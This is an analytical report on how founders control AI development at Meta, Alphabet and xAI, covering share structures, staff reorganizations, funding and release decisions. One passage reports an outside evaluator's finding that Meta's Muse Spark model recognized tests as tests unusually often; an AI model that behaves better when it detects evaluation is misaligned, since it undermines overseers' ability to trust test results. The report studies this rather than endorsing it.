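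A founder overcomes refusal at every level by dismissing the people who refuse, but this works less well with engineers than with directors. He can replace a director with almost anyone he trusts. If only six people know how to operate a system and all six refuse his order, dismissing them leaves nobody who can carry it out. He could try to hire replacements from a rival, but they would need time to learn the system, and people who had heard why the job was vacant might not want it.

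How much staff can limit a founder by refusing or quitting depends on what he wants done. One engineer with enough access can stop a run, copy the weights or release a finished model, so the founder needs only one who is willing. Training a better model takes many specialists working together for months, so he needs a good number of them to stay until AI systems can do most of that work.

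## Zuckerberg's direction of Meta's superintelligence work

From April 2025, Zuckerberg used his power at Meta to replace the people who built its AI models, roughly double its spending on computers, and find ways to pay for them while giving up few votes. None of the decisions below went to a shareholder meeting.

| Decision | Who led it | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Buy 49% of Scale AI and hire its chief executive | Zuckerberg | About two months from the first phone call |
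| Put Meta's AI teams into one division | Zuckerberg | Under three weeks from the Scale deal |
| Split that division into four units | Alexandr Wang | Seven weeks from its creation |
| Build a new family of models | Wang | Nine months to the first release |
| Hold back the Muse agent | Zuckerberg | "A few months" |
| Create non-voting shares | Zuckerberg and a board committee | Eight months of talks |

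### Hiring the adviser

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4, the latest in a family of models that anyone could download and run. It got a lukewarm reception. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that he expected a really big year for AI, but in private he was asking outsiders what to do, including Wang, who ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers.

*A 44-minute call and a memo* (Witman, 2026) summarizes a podcast interview in which Zuckerberg and Wang described what followed. Zuckerberg messaged Wang to ask for a call, and they talked for about 44 minutes. Two days later, Wang sent him a long memo about what he would do in Zuckerberg's position. He advised Zuckerberg to rely on a small number of very good people and to be willing to start over.

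Zuckerberg took Wang's advice and hired him. In June Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale, valuing the company at about $29 billion, and Wang, then 28, became Meta's chief AI officer. Meta's shareholders had no vote on the deal, because Delaware law does not require a company's shareholders to approve its purchase of a stake in another company. Directors would ordinarily vote on a purchase this large, but if any objected, the deal went ahead anyway.

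Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time of Llama 4, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Zuckerberg had lost confidence in everyone involved in the model. LeCun had left to start his own company and had reasons to be critical. But his account fits Zuckerberg's own statement on the podcast that he had been unhappy with the direction of Llama 4 and was prepared to rebuild the team.

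Zuckerberg did much of the recruiting in person. Bloomberg reported in June 2025 that he met candidates at his homes in Palo Alto and Lake Tahoe and rearranged desks at Meta's headquarters so the new staff would sit near him. LiFO, a Greek news site, reported that he personally recruited more than 50 researchers from rivals. Fortune (2025) reported rumors of $100 million offers to researchers at OpenAI, whose chief research officer, Mark Chen, compared the experience to a burglary.

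The $100 million figure may be misleading. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped to spread it while his company was losing staff, and Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received such offers. Researchers' pay was also a small part of the cost of the new effort. Even if 50 recruits had each received $100 million, the total of $5 billion would have been about a third of what Meta paid for its stake in Scale.

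According to press reports in the summer of 2025, Zuckerberg tried to buy two young AI companies, Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab, but both founders refused. His voting control at Meta gave him no power over them, but he could still recruit their colleagues. Within weeks, he hired Safe Superintelligence's chief executive, Daniel Gross. More than a year later, Meta hired Thinking Machines co-founder Luke Metz, according to MediaPost's *Meta Hires Thinking Machines Lab Co-Founder For 'Superintelligence' Efforts* (2026).

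### The new lab and its reorganizations

On 30 June 2025 Zuckerberg told staff in a memo that all of Meta's work on large AI models would move into a new division, Meta Superintelligence Labs. The division combined the Llama teams, the AI product teams and FAIR, the research group LeCun founded in 2013, with a new lab to develop the next generation of models. In the memo, Zuckerberg wrote that he was "fully committed to doing what it takes" for Meta to lead.

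Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, was in charge of the division and led it with Nat Friedman, the former head of the software company GitHub, according to Fortune. LeCun remained chief AI scientist, as Entrepreneur's *Mark Zuckerberg Reveals Meta Superintelligence Labs* noted, but in July Zuckerberg named Shengjia Zhao, formerly of OpenAI, chief scientist of the new division. It was fairly clear that Zhao, rather than LeCun, would work on the main models.

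The new lab was called TBD Lab, short for "to be determined". It was deliberately small because Zuckerberg had come to believe that a few people who each understood the whole project would do better than a big organization. But by August Wang oversaw thousands of people in the wider division. Meta had also paused hiring by then, citing budget planning. That month Wang led another reorganization that split the division into four units for research, superintelligence, products and infrastructure (Fortune).

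Meta's AI teams had already been through several reorganizations when Wang was still in talks to join, as Fortune noted at the time. Bosworth later called 2025 a hugely chaotic year for building the lab and its infrastructure, according to Techzine's *Meta-CTO*. Zuckerberg's authority made it easy to change the organization but didn't ensure that the new arrangements would work.

In October 2025 Meta cut about 600 jobs from the division. Wang, who announced the cuts, spared TBD Lab and argued that with fewer people, decisions would need fewer conversations. LeCun, who by then reported to Wang, said in November that he was leaving. He had long argued that large language models, on which Meta was spending most of its money, would not lead to human-level intelligence.

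LeCun's departure shows that even a prominent employee can fail to restrain a founder by leaving. He had won the Turing Award, computing's highest honor, and had led Meta's AI research for over a decade. His exit did not change Meta's plans, because he was not building the models that Zuckerberg wanted. Losing a dozen lesser-known people from TBD Lab would probably have hurt Meta much more.

Meta made bigger changes in May 2026, when it laid off roughly a tenth of its staff and moved about 7,000 employees into AI teams. Executives hoped that AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision) would take over much of the work and the savings would help pay for computers. By the end of September, Meta had 66,775 employees, 15% fewer than a year earlier.

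At a staff meeting in July, Zuckerberg said that the development of Meta's AI agents over the previous four months "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected". He admitted that the restructuring had been messier than it should have been and that the bets behind it had not yet paid off. He expected better results within three to six months. The Decoder's *Meta's AI agent push is moving slower than Zuckerberg planned* describes the recording of these remarks, which Reuters obtained.

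Wang gave the same meeting a more optimistic account, saying that a model then in training, code-named Watermelon, had caught up with OpenAI's GPT-5.5, though he did not specify the benchmarks. He later wrote that Zuckerberg had been talking about the whole industry and not about Meta. That is possible, since executives had based some of their optimism in January on Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code. In either case, Zuckerberg had reorganized Meta and moved thousands of people into new jobs based on a wrong forecast of when the technology would be ready.

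Meta also backed away from a smaller order because of staff resistance and a security problem. In April it installed software that recorded American employees' mouse movements and other computer activity to produce training data, and Bosworth told them they could not opt out. Meta paused the program after it exposed potentially sensitive data. By July Bosworth was promising that only volunteers would take part if the program restarted.

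### Paying for computers without giving up votes

Meta's capital spending rose from $28 billion in 2023 to $72.2 billion in 2025, and the company expects to spend about twice that in 2026. Most of the money now goes on data centers and the equipment in them. Zuckerberg said on the podcast Cheeky Pint in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had committed around $100 billion or $200 billion at the end of 2025, before they had seen the new models. He was speaking loosely, but the spending Meta expects for 2026 falls within that range.

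According to Wang, Susan Li, Meta's chief financial officer, took him aside several times at an executive gathering in Hawaii to warn him that the financial results would be very bad if the model failed. Her warnings did not stop the spending. She seems to have considered the spending already decided, and to have warned Wang because the model's quality could still be influenced.

Most of the money comes from advertising, and spending it does not reduce Zuckerberg's voting power. Meta (2026) reported that its operations produced $32.8 billion in cash in the third quarter of 2026, while it spent $34.9 billion on capital projects, leaving free cash flow of negative $2.1 billion. Meta still had $82.5 billion in cash and securities, so it was in no danger of running out soon, but its business no longer produced enough cash to cover this rate of spending.

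Borrowing is the simplest alternative to selling shares, because lenders get interest and no vote. Meta sold $30 billion of bonds in October 2025. That month it also announced a $27 billion joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl Capital to build Hyperion, a huge data center in Louisiana. Funds run by Blue Owl own 80% of the venture and Meta owns 20%. The funds' stake is in the data center rather than in Meta, so it gives them no vote against Zuckerberg. Meta rents the site from the venture for an initial four years, with options to extend. It still carries much of the risk, because it has promised to cover part of the investors' loss if it leaves early and the site has lost too much value.

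In January 2026 Zuckerberg set up Meta Compute to plan and build this infrastructure. He said Meta intended to build tens of gigawatts of capacity within the decade; one gigawatt is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. By October the company had more than five gigawatts. He chose Santosh Janardhan to lead the technical side, Gross to plan future capacity, and Dina Powell McCormick to deal with governments and financing. Powell McCormick had supervised Zuckerberg as a Meta director until December 2025, and within a few weeks she was working for him as the company's president.

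Selling new shares is harder to reconcile with founder control, so Meta planned the non-voting Class C shares. In May 2026, management showed the board its forecasts of how much money Meta would need. Rijo (2026), in *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions*, quotes the directors' worry that Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI would raise the available money first. Even so, Zuckerberg and the board's special committee took eight months and 33 committee meetings to agree on terms.

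This is the best-documented case of Meta's directors resisting Zuckerberg. The three committee members thought it unfair to other shareholders that he could turn his stock into cash and keep his control. According to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg's Meta deal explained*, his representatives responded over the summer by repeatedly raising the idea of a large pay package in shares. By early September the three directors were discussing their options if he refused to compromise, including resigning from the board. Then, at a dinner with a larger group of directors, he told them he planned to put his Palo Alto house up for sale four days later. The two sides reached most of a deal by mid-September.

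The directors had some bargaining power because Delaware law requires a board to approve a charter amendment before shareholders can adopt it. Zuckerberg could have replaced them, but a court would have been much more skeptical of a deal he had in effect negotiated with himself. The committee obtained limits on how quickly he could sell the new shares, but not the sunset it had asked for.

After the board agreed to the new charter, Zuckerberg's holding companies approved it by written consent on 20 October. Meta's *Schedule 14C* (2026), the notice to other shareholders, lists seven companies that signed. Together they held 56.1% of the votes, so no other shareholder needed to sign. The charter takes effect on 19 January 2027.

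On 26 October, rather than wait until January, Meta priced an offering of $25 billion in Class A shares at $625 a share (Meta). It used forward sales, in which banks borrow existing shares and sell them to investors, and Meta issues new shares and receives the money later. At that price, Meta would issue 40 million shares, which would lower Zuckerberg's voting power from 60.6% to about 60.2%.

Meta sold another $12.5 billion of preferred stock, which pays 6.5% a year and converts in August 2029 into Class A shares, or into Class C shares once that class exists and certain other conditions are met. Meta also plans to sell about $60 billion of Class C shares gradually on the stock exchange after January (Meta). Even if it raised that $60 billion by selling Class A shares at $625 instead, Zuckerberg would have about 59% of the votes.

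Within days, union pension funds and other investors sued Zuckerberg and the directors in Delaware to stop the plan, arguing that it would let him sell billions of dollars in shares while cementing his control (Law360's *Meta Investors Say No-Vote Stock Plan Benefits Zuckerberg*). *Meta shareholders sue Zuckerberg to block his non-voting share plan* (Dina, 2026) quotes their complaint that he "has always been fixated with his control". A similar lawsuit ended his previous attempt in 2017, but this plan should be easier to defend because a committee argued with him for eight months.

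### Which models Meta releases, and when

Zuckerberg had been the best-known advocate of publishing model weights, and in 2024 he wrote a public letter calling open source the path forward for AI. He was more cautious in a July 2025 letter, *Personal Superintelligence*, where he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open source. He also argued that AI should help individuals pursue their own goals instead of being directed centrally.

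Meta stopped treating the publication of model weights as a principle and began deciding model by model. It released the new division's first model, Muse Spark, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. Wang said that some later models would be open, according to Business Novinite, a Bulgarian news site. When Muse Wonder followed in October, outside developers could use only the weaker of its two versions through Meta's programming interface, VentureBeat reported.

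This change increases what Zuckerberg could control in a takeoff. Each open release permanently gives away some power, but Meta can change what a closed model does, raise its price or switch it off. In an August 2026 essay, Zuckerberg again argued against concentrating AI power in a few hands (Mion, 2026, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Giving everybody a Muse agent would spread the benefits of AI widely, but users would depend on Meta for access.

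Muse Spark also shows how long it takes to carry out an order to build a better model. The division had its first models working internally by January 2026, after about six months, but Bosworth said they still needed a tremendous amount of work before anyone could use them (Outlook Business' *Project Avocado & Mango*). Wang said the team had rebuilt everything, including the infrastructure, the model design and the systems that prepare training data. The result was still weak at coding, and it took another six months to produce Muse Wonder, which Meta calls its first frontier model. Zuckerberg found a new leader for the work in about two months, but he waited about eighteen months from that first phone call for a model he could call frontier.

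Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark recognized tests as tests more often than any other model Apollo had observed. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave better in the test, so good results would be weaker evidence that it will later do what Meta's staff tell it.

Zuckerberg's personal control over releases is clearest in the case of the Muse agent, an app that handles errands such as shopping and booking travel. Meta launched it in the United States on 8 September 2026. A week later he wrote that the company had delayed it for several months to work on safety and security, without first asking its rivals to do the same (ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026)). In a later interview he put it in the first person, saying "I held Muse back for a few months", according to Asianet Newsable's *Meta CEO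 Mark Zuckerberg Admits AI Moved Faster Than Metaverse Vision*.

There is no reason to doubt that Zuckerberg could delay a product, but the explanation is his own, and he gave it after a successful launch. In the same months he told staff that agents had improved more slowly than he expected. Both accounts could be true, since an agent might be good enough to release in early summer and still fall short of what he had hoped for in January. An agent that can read someone's email and spend their money also needs good security to be worth having. It is therefore hard to tell how much revenue, if any, Meta gave up for safety, or whether he would make the same choice if a rival were about to overtake him.

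In the September post he also said that Meta had committed most of its computing power to serving users rather than racing toward recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. If Meta kept to this during a takeoff, it would give up some speed. But this is a promise in a social media post, and much of the hardware can do either job. In October Meta told investors that its capacity let it shift resources among training models, growing its core business and supporting new products.

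### What Zuckerberg leaves to Wang

Zuckerberg chose the people, agreed to the spending and decided when to launch the agent. Wang and his researchers decided how to build the models. None of these accounts shows Zuckerberg choosing a model's design or starting a training run. When he was about to commit $100 billion or more, he asked Wang whether Wang was sure it would work, which suggests he thought Wang knew better than he did.

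Zuckerberg follows the product closely. He has put cameras in his gym so that Muse can watch him practice mixed martial arts and coach him in the one-minute breaks between rounds, and he treats this as a test of how good the agent is. On the podcast, Wang said he hadn't known it counted as a test, then added, "So noted." The reply was a joke, but it suggests how the founder's preferences can reach the lab without a formal order, since Wang now knows one of the tests Zuckerberg uses to judge the product.

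Wang's position depends entirely on Zuckerberg, who brought him in over more senior scientists and could replace him as quickly as he replaced the leaders of Llama. Zuckerberg also depends on Wang, though less completely. If Wang said that a training run had to continue, or that a model was too dangerous to release, Zuckerberg could overrule him but would need another expert to judge whether Wang was right. Zuckerberg has found such an expert in about two months before, but that might be too long in a fast takeoff.

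## Alphabet's founders and the managers who run its AI

Page and Brin control Alphabet only if they vote together, and their combined majority is much smaller than Zuckerberg's at Meta. Neither has held an executive post since December 2019. Pichai runs the company, and one of his senior managers runs Google DeepMind, the unit that builds the Gemini models. So the founders hold the votes while managers mostly direct the AI, although Brin now directs some of it too.

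### A majority that needs both founders

Alphabet has three classes of shares. Each Class A share carries one vote and each Class B share carries ten, as at Meta, while Class C shares normally carry none, according to Alphabet's *Prospectus Supplement* (2026). The public can trade Class A and Class C shares.

Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026) lists each founder's holding on 6 April 2026. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the share counts.

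| Holder | Voting shares | Share of all votes |
|---|---|---|
| Larry Page | 389.1 million Class B | 27.4% |
| Sergey Brin | 358.9 million Class B | 25.3% |
| Other Class B holders | 87.8 million Class B | 6.2% |
| Everyone else | 5,823.6 million Class A | 41.1% |

*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the June shareholder meeting, reports that the founders hold 52.7% of the votes and that all Class B shares together carry 58.9%. Of the 14,181 million total votes, Class B has 8,358 million, of which the founders hold 7,480 million. The rest of Class B belongs to other early insiders, such as John Doerr, a venture capitalist who has been a director since 1999. These insiders can vote against the founders, so 52.7% is the better measure of founder control. If they all sold, their shares would turn into Class A and the founders' share of the votes would rise to about 55.9%.

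The founders have 778 million more votes than everyone else combined. As at Meta, selling one ten-vote Class B share shrinks that lead by eleven votes, so together they could sell about 70.8 million shares before losing the majority. That is less than a tenth of their Class B stock, while Zuckerberg could sell nearly a third of his. Either founder could end the joint majority alone by selling about a fifth of his Class B shares.

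If Page and Brin voted against each other, the holders of the remaining 47.3% of the votes would decide the outcome. Page would need about 48% of those votes, and Brin about 52%. The asset manager BlackRock has about 2.5% of all votes, more than the gap between the two founders. In a serious quarrel between them, big investment funds would therefore choose the winner, much as they do at an ordinary company.

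Page and Brin would also lose their joint majority if either sold all his Class B shares. Brin would have about 34% of the votes if Page sold, and Page would have about 36% if Brin sold. The remaining founder could still be the most powerful shareholder by a wide margin, but he would need other shareholders' votes to remove a director.

### Raising money without losing the majority

Google created the non-voting Class C shares in 2014. According to a recent investor proposal for equal voting, reproduced in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)*, other shareholders opposed the plan, and it passed mainly because of the insiders' ten-vote shares. Class C now makes up 45% of Alphabet's stock. The company pays its staff in these shares, and in June 2026 shareholders approved another 200 million for this purpose.

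Class C could also have let the founders sell about half of their stock and keep every vote. To prevent this, Page and Brin signed agreements when Google created the class. Broadly, each had to give up a Class B share for every Class C share he sold. Under these terms, they could together sell about 70.8 million shares of each class, worth about $51 billion at the closing prices of 2 June 2026, before losing their voting majority. The rule is stricter than the deal Zuckerberg reached with Meta's directors, which lets him sell a fifth of his Class C shares without giving up any votes.

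Alphabet used both of its traded classes to raise money in June 2026, partly for AI infrastructure and computers.

| Part of the June 2026 offering | Amount |
|---|---|
| Class A and Class C shares sold to the public | $18 billion |
| Class A and Class C shares sold to Berkshire Hathaway | $10 billion |
| Preferred stock that converts into Class A or Class C after about three years | $16.75 billion |
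| Class A and Class C shares that Alphabet may sell gradually | Up to $40 billion |

The $40 billion program is mainly a new way of handling the tax on employees' share awards, so not all of the $85 billion is new money for AI. The sales to the public and to Berkshire lowered the founders' voting share from 52.7% to about 52.6%. Even if Alphabet sold the entire $40 billion as Class A shares, and half of the preferred stock converted into Class A at around the June price, Page and Brin would still have about 52.1% of the votes.

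Issuing new shares is therefore unlikely to end the founders' control. Alphabet would have to issue 778 million Class A shares to end their voting majority, which would raise about $280 billion at the June price, and it could issue non-voting Class C shares instead. The founders are much more likely to lose control by selling shares or disagreeing with each other.

### What the other shareholders asked for in 2026

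NorthStar, which made a similar proposal at Meta, joined Mercy Investment in asking Alphabet to move to one vote per share over about seven years. They pointed out that Page and Brin had kept voting control after they stopped leading the company. The board replied that the existing structure gave Alphabet stability and strategic flexibility, and that its independent chair helped keep managers accountable. The proposal received 31.1% of the vote.

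*Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* estimates that support was 95.9% if Class B is left out. This assumes that every Class B holder voted with the board, which is plausible for the founders but less certain for the others. A more cautious estimate removes only the founders' 7,480 million votes, as with Zuckerberg's at Meta, and puts support among everybody else at about 79%, a little below Meta's 85%.

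The pension plan of the United Church of Canada made a narrower proposal, to add oversight of AI to the charter of the board's Audit Committee. It received 3.7% of the votes, or about 9% excluding the founders' votes. The board replied that the full board was responsible for the risks of AI, and that its committees already covered the legal and operational ones. The board had created one of those committees, the Risk and Compliance Committee, in October 2025, and it met once that year.

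Other proposals about AI did better but would also have failed under equal voting. Excluding Class B shares, about 29% of votes supported a report on AI-generated misinformation, and about 38% supported one on the oversight of data used in AI. Most outside investors want to be able to outvote the founders, but they have shown much less interest in changing how the board supervises AI. These results give little reason to expect that a new majority would restrain Google DeepMind if Page and Brin lost theirs.

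### Who gives the orders at Google DeepMind

Page was chief executive of Google from 2011 to 2015, then of Alphabet until December 2019. Brin was Alphabet's president while Page ran it. Pichai succeeded Page at Google in 2015 and at Alphabet in 2019. He owns about 228,000 Class A shares, which carry a tiny fraction of the votes, so his authority depends on the board's support.

Until 2023 Google had two big AI research groups: Google Brain, which started inside the company, and DeepMind, a London laboratory that Google bought in 2014. In April 2023 Google combined them as Google DeepMind. *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research* (Alba and Love, 2023) described the merger as Google's latest attempt to keep from falling behind. Demis Hassabis, a founder of DeepMind, led the combined unit for the next three years.

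Demis Hassabis no longer runs Google DeepMind. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reported in August that he was handing over daily operations to become the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the unit's chief technology officer, took charge and reports to Pichai. His responsibilities include developing Gemini models, according to Agentpedia's *Google DeepMind Shift and Discovery Loop*.

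| Person | Formal position | Part in directing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive and director | Supervises the head of Google DeepMind |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Senior vice president | Runs Google DeepMind from day to day |
| Demis Hassabis | Chairman of Google DeepMind, chief scientist of Alphabet | Advises on strategy and science |
| Sergey Brin | Director and employee | Works with Gemini staff and sends them memos |
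| Larry Page | Director and employee | Supervises through the board |

The title of chairman can mislead because Google DeepMind is a unit of Google, and an order to train or release a Gemini model would normally go from Pichai to Kavukcuoglu and then to his staff. Hassabis may have great influence over both men, but he has chosen to leave that chain of command. He told staff he wanted time to focus on the big picture because he felt artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks, was close.

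Pichai could choose who ran the unit, but he couldn't stop several other senior people from leaving at the same time. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist and an employee for 27 years, started a company called Discovery Loop with three well-known colleagues, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. Gemini's co-lead and other top researchers had already gone to rivals. The next major model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and some staff told Axios that low morale was part of the reason.

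Hassabis, Pichai and Kavukcuoglu announced the change in memos. Page and Brin may well have approved it privately, since a chief executive would take a risk by replacing the head of the company's AI work without consulting the two men who can replace his board. But Pichai made the new arrangement official, and Kavukcuoglu reports to him.

### What Brin does

Brin and Page are both still employees of Alphabet, each with a salary of $1 a year. Being an employee gives Brin an ordinary reason to be in the building and talk to engineers, but Alphabet doesn't list an executive job for him. The public knows what he does there mainly from his memos, which other people gave to reporters.

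Sergey Brin advised the staff who work on Gemini to come to the office at least every weekday, and called 60 hours a week the "sweet spot" for productivity. *Sergey Brin told Google’s AI staff that working 60 hours a week* (Ma, 2025) describes this as a recommendation. It is unusual for a director to send staff such advice, because the chief executive and the managers under him normally set working hours. A chief executive who wanted 60-hour weeks could have made them a policy.

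In spring 2026, Google became worried that Anthropic's models were better at writing software, and Google DeepMind formed a "strike team" of researchers and engineers to catch up. According to TechRadar's *We must urgently bridge the gap*, Brin wrote to staff that "we must urgently bridge the gap in agentic execution", the ability of AI agents to complete long tasks. He wanted Google's models to write most of its code.

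Accounts differ on how much of this Brin directed:

- Wallstreetcn's *Anthropic Closes In* (2026) credits him with assembling the team himself.
- Machine Heart's *Can Google Catch Up* has a headline that makes him its leader, but the article names Sebastian Borgeaud, an engineer who had overseen an early stage of Gemini's training.
- Capital Brief's *Google launches strike team to improve AI coding models* describes both Brin and Kavukcuoglu as directly involved.

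These accounts largely repeat one report by the technology news site The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. Most likely, Borgeaud led the team, while Brin pushed for it and followed it closely.

Brin's memo may have contained one real order. *Founder Sergey Brin personally participated* (2026), from the Taiwanese technology site KOCPC, reports that he required all engineers to use Google's internal AI agents for complex tasks. If that is accurate, he told staff how to do their jobs without holding a post that gave him the authority to do so. This is weak evidence that he can overrule managers, because Kavukcuoglu was working on the same project and presumably wanted the same thing, so staff did not have to choose between them.

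Brin has also chosen an area that would matter a great deal in a takeoff. Wallstreetcn reported that he linked the coding work to AI that improves itself. It also reported that AI writes nearly 100% of the code at Anthropic and 50% at Google, though such percentages depend heavily on what a company counts as written by AI. If AI systems come to do most of Google's AI research, Brin will probably know the people who built them.

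An engineer who gets a memo from Brin knows that he founded the company, sits on its board and has a quarter of the votes. Most engineers would take the memo seriously whatever his job title. Their managers might find it easier to adopt his suggestion than to explain to him why they hadn't. He can get a lot done this way as long as Pichai and Kavukcuoglu do not object.

### What is known of Page

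Page has more votes than Brin but a much smaller visible role in Alphabet's AI work. Most of the public evidence of his involvement concerns his seat on the board, which met eight times in 2025. He attended at least three-quarters of the meetings he was supposed to attend.

He also chairs the board's Executive Committee, whose other members are Brin and Pichai. The committee can act on "certain high-level business and strategic matters", and the founders outnumber the chief executive two to one. They could conveniently use it to direct Pichai formally, but it did not meet in 2025. They may have settled things by phone or been content to leave them to him.

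Page remains distant despite his interest in AI. His father studied neural networks in the 1960s, and early in his career Page claimed to have built Google solely to found an AI company, according to Hodson's 2019 magazine article *DeepMind and Google*. While Page was Alphabet's chief executive, he was the closest thing Hassabis had to a boss. He was also DeepMind's most powerful sympathizer while its founders tried to stop Google from having sole control of their most advanced work.

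### How DeepMind tried to keep control of advanced AI

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 to build AGI. Google bought it in January 2014 for $600 million. Hodson writes that DeepMind had plenty of cash, so Hassabis did not need to sell, and that he spent much of 2013 negotiating the terms. He wanted Google's money and computers without handing over control of what DeepMind might build.

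The two companies therefore signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement. If DeepMind ever created AGI, a panel called the Ethics Board would control the core technology, so Google could not take it over by itself despite owning DeepMind. One of Hodson's sources believed the agreement gave DeepMind solid legal backing, and another told him all three founders were on the panel. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about it, so the evidence for what the contract did comes from unnamed people close to the deal.

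Even if the contract was as strong as they believed, it had the obvious weakness that it applied to AGI, and people disagree about what counts as AGI. Google could have used each new system in its products while maintaining that none was yet AGI. The contract also left Google as DeepMind's only shareholder, with an owner's usual power over budgets and senior jobs. A panel that controlled AGI would have had little say over the years of work leading up to it.

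Ten people familiar with Hassabis' time at Google told Reuters (2025) that he and his DeepMind co-founders tried to isolate the lab from corporate interference. He worked for several years to spin it off, or at least to arrange for it to operate independently.

One of the ideas was a legal structure used by nonprofit groups. DeepMind's founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they hoped to build, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021). A nonprofit has no shareholders to elect its directors. If DeepMind had become one, Page and Brin would have had no right to choose its managers, even if they had replaced Alphabet's whole board.

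Hassabis had some bargaining power. Many of his researchers felt more loyal to him than to Google, and they might have joined a rival if he had left. DeepMind's successes also brought Google good publicity, especially in 2016, when DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat a world champion at the board game Go.

But DeepMind could not fund itself. In 2017 it spent £200 million on staff alone, charged other Alphabet companies £54 million for its services, and lost £282 million. To become independent, it would have needed Google to keep paying its bills after giving up control, or another backer willing to spend as much. Its founders also had money at stake, because they had to stay for several years to collect their full payment from the sale. One source told Hodson that Alphabet had delayed the full payment by two years.

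Google had meanwhile begun to absorb parts of DeepMind. Suleyman had set up a health division there in 2016, with a panel of outsiders to review its work. In November 2018 Google announced a health division of its own, and within days it took over the DeepMind team that made an app for hospitals. Suleyman, who had co-founded DeepMind with Hassabis, left in December 2019, as DeepMind (2019) announced. Page, Hassabis's closest ally at the top of Alphabet, stepped down as its chief executive the same month.

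The talks went on for more than a year after that. In April 2021, Hassabis told staff on a video call that negotiations for a more autonomous structure were over. An ethics board would review DeepMind's research and its applications, but most of its members would be senior Google executives, whereas the panel planned in 2014 was supposed to keep Google from controlling AGI alone.

The most likely reason for the failure is that Google had little to gain from agreeing. It already owned DeepMind, and the closer DeepMind came to building something powerful, the more Google would lose by letting it go. Alphabet's directors would also have struggled to explain to shareholders why they were giving up control of promising research while still paying for it. Hassabis could threaten to leave, but Google would have kept the code, the computers and any staff who stayed.

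Page's role is harder to judge. He was Alphabet's chief executive for most of the period and was sympathetic to DeepMind, and he and Brin could have outvoted every other shareholder, but DeepMind did not get its independence while he was in charge. He may have liked Hassabis' research without wanting to give up ownership of it, or he may have thought that the other directors would resist. Either way, his goodwill did not protect DeepMind after he left the job.

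The 2023 merger made separating DeepMind from Google much less practical. Before the merger, DeepMind was a research laboratory that Google could in principle have spun off. The combined unit builds Gemini, which Google uses throughout its business, and includes many people who never worked for the original DeepMind.

Dean has since left Google and obtained some of what Hassabis wanted. His new company, Discovery Loop, is a public benefit corporation, which means its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. Google will invest in it and sell it computing services but will not own it outright. Dean told The New York Times that the company might make decisions that were not purely in its financial interest. He could get these terms because he was starting something new. Google kept Gemini and control over it.

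### Dismissal more than command

Page and Brin have two of the ten seats on Alphabet's board, so they can't block a decision there. As shareholders, they can veto a change to the charter or the sale of the whole company, but not the release of a Gemini model.

The founders' main formal power is therefore dismissal. Together they can remove directors, although calling the necessary meeting would take about three weeks. They might not have to remove anyone. Doerr and another director, Ram Shriram, have served alongside them since the 1990s, and if both took their side, the founders would need only two more votes for a majority of the board. Doerr and Shriram also hold two of the three seats on the committee that sets Pichai's pay. In March 2026 the committee gave him share awards with a target value of about $385 million.

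Pichai probably avoids decisions that he expects the founders to reject. Such influence leaves little public evidence, because if he drops a plan after talking with Page, outsiders see only that Google did not act.

Brin also has a limited kind of command. He can ask engineers for things directly, and they often seem to comply. But each of his known requests pushed staff to work faster and catch up with Anthropic, which Google's managers also wanted. There is no public example of Brin ordering a training run, a release or a halt against the wishes of Pichai or the head of Google DeepMind, so nobody outside the company knows whom the engineers would obey in such a conflict.

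Alphabet's board could end this uncertainty in a single meeting by giving Brin an executive post with authority over Gemini. He would then formally command engineers he already works with. To get the job, he would need the directors' consent, or Page's votes if they refused.

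## How Musk's xAI merged with X and became part of SpaceX

Zuckerberg, Page and Brin came to control AI developers because they already controlled the companies that built them. Musk founded xAI to develop AI about six years after he failed to get control of OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT. He then merged xAI with X, his social network, and sold the combined company to SpaceX, his rocket company. He held a majority of the votes in all three firms, so he controlled xAI before and after both deals. The deals changed who paid for xAI, who else owned it, and how much outsiders could learn about it.

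### The argument over OpenAI

Musk helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit in 2015, partly because he did not trust Google with advanced AI. He told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson in 2023 that Larry Page had once called him a "speciesist" for siding with humans over machines. By 2017 OpenAI's leaders believed they needed far more money for computers than donors would give, and discussed setting up a company that could sell shares.

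According to OpenAI, Musk wanted to be this company's chief executive and own most of it. Emails made public in his later lawsuit against OpenAI show that in September 2017 he proposed letting investors in the first big funding round, most of which he would provide, appoint four directors. Common shareholders would elect three more, starting with Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, who had founded OpenAI with him. Musk wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly". He expected the board to grow to 12 people, or 16 if it ended up deciding the fate of the world, which would have reduced his four seats to a third or a quarter of the total.

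But he also proposed that all but one of the existing directors would have to agree before anyone new could join. On a board of seven, any two of his four appointees could have blocked every new member, so he could have kept his majority for as long as he wanted.

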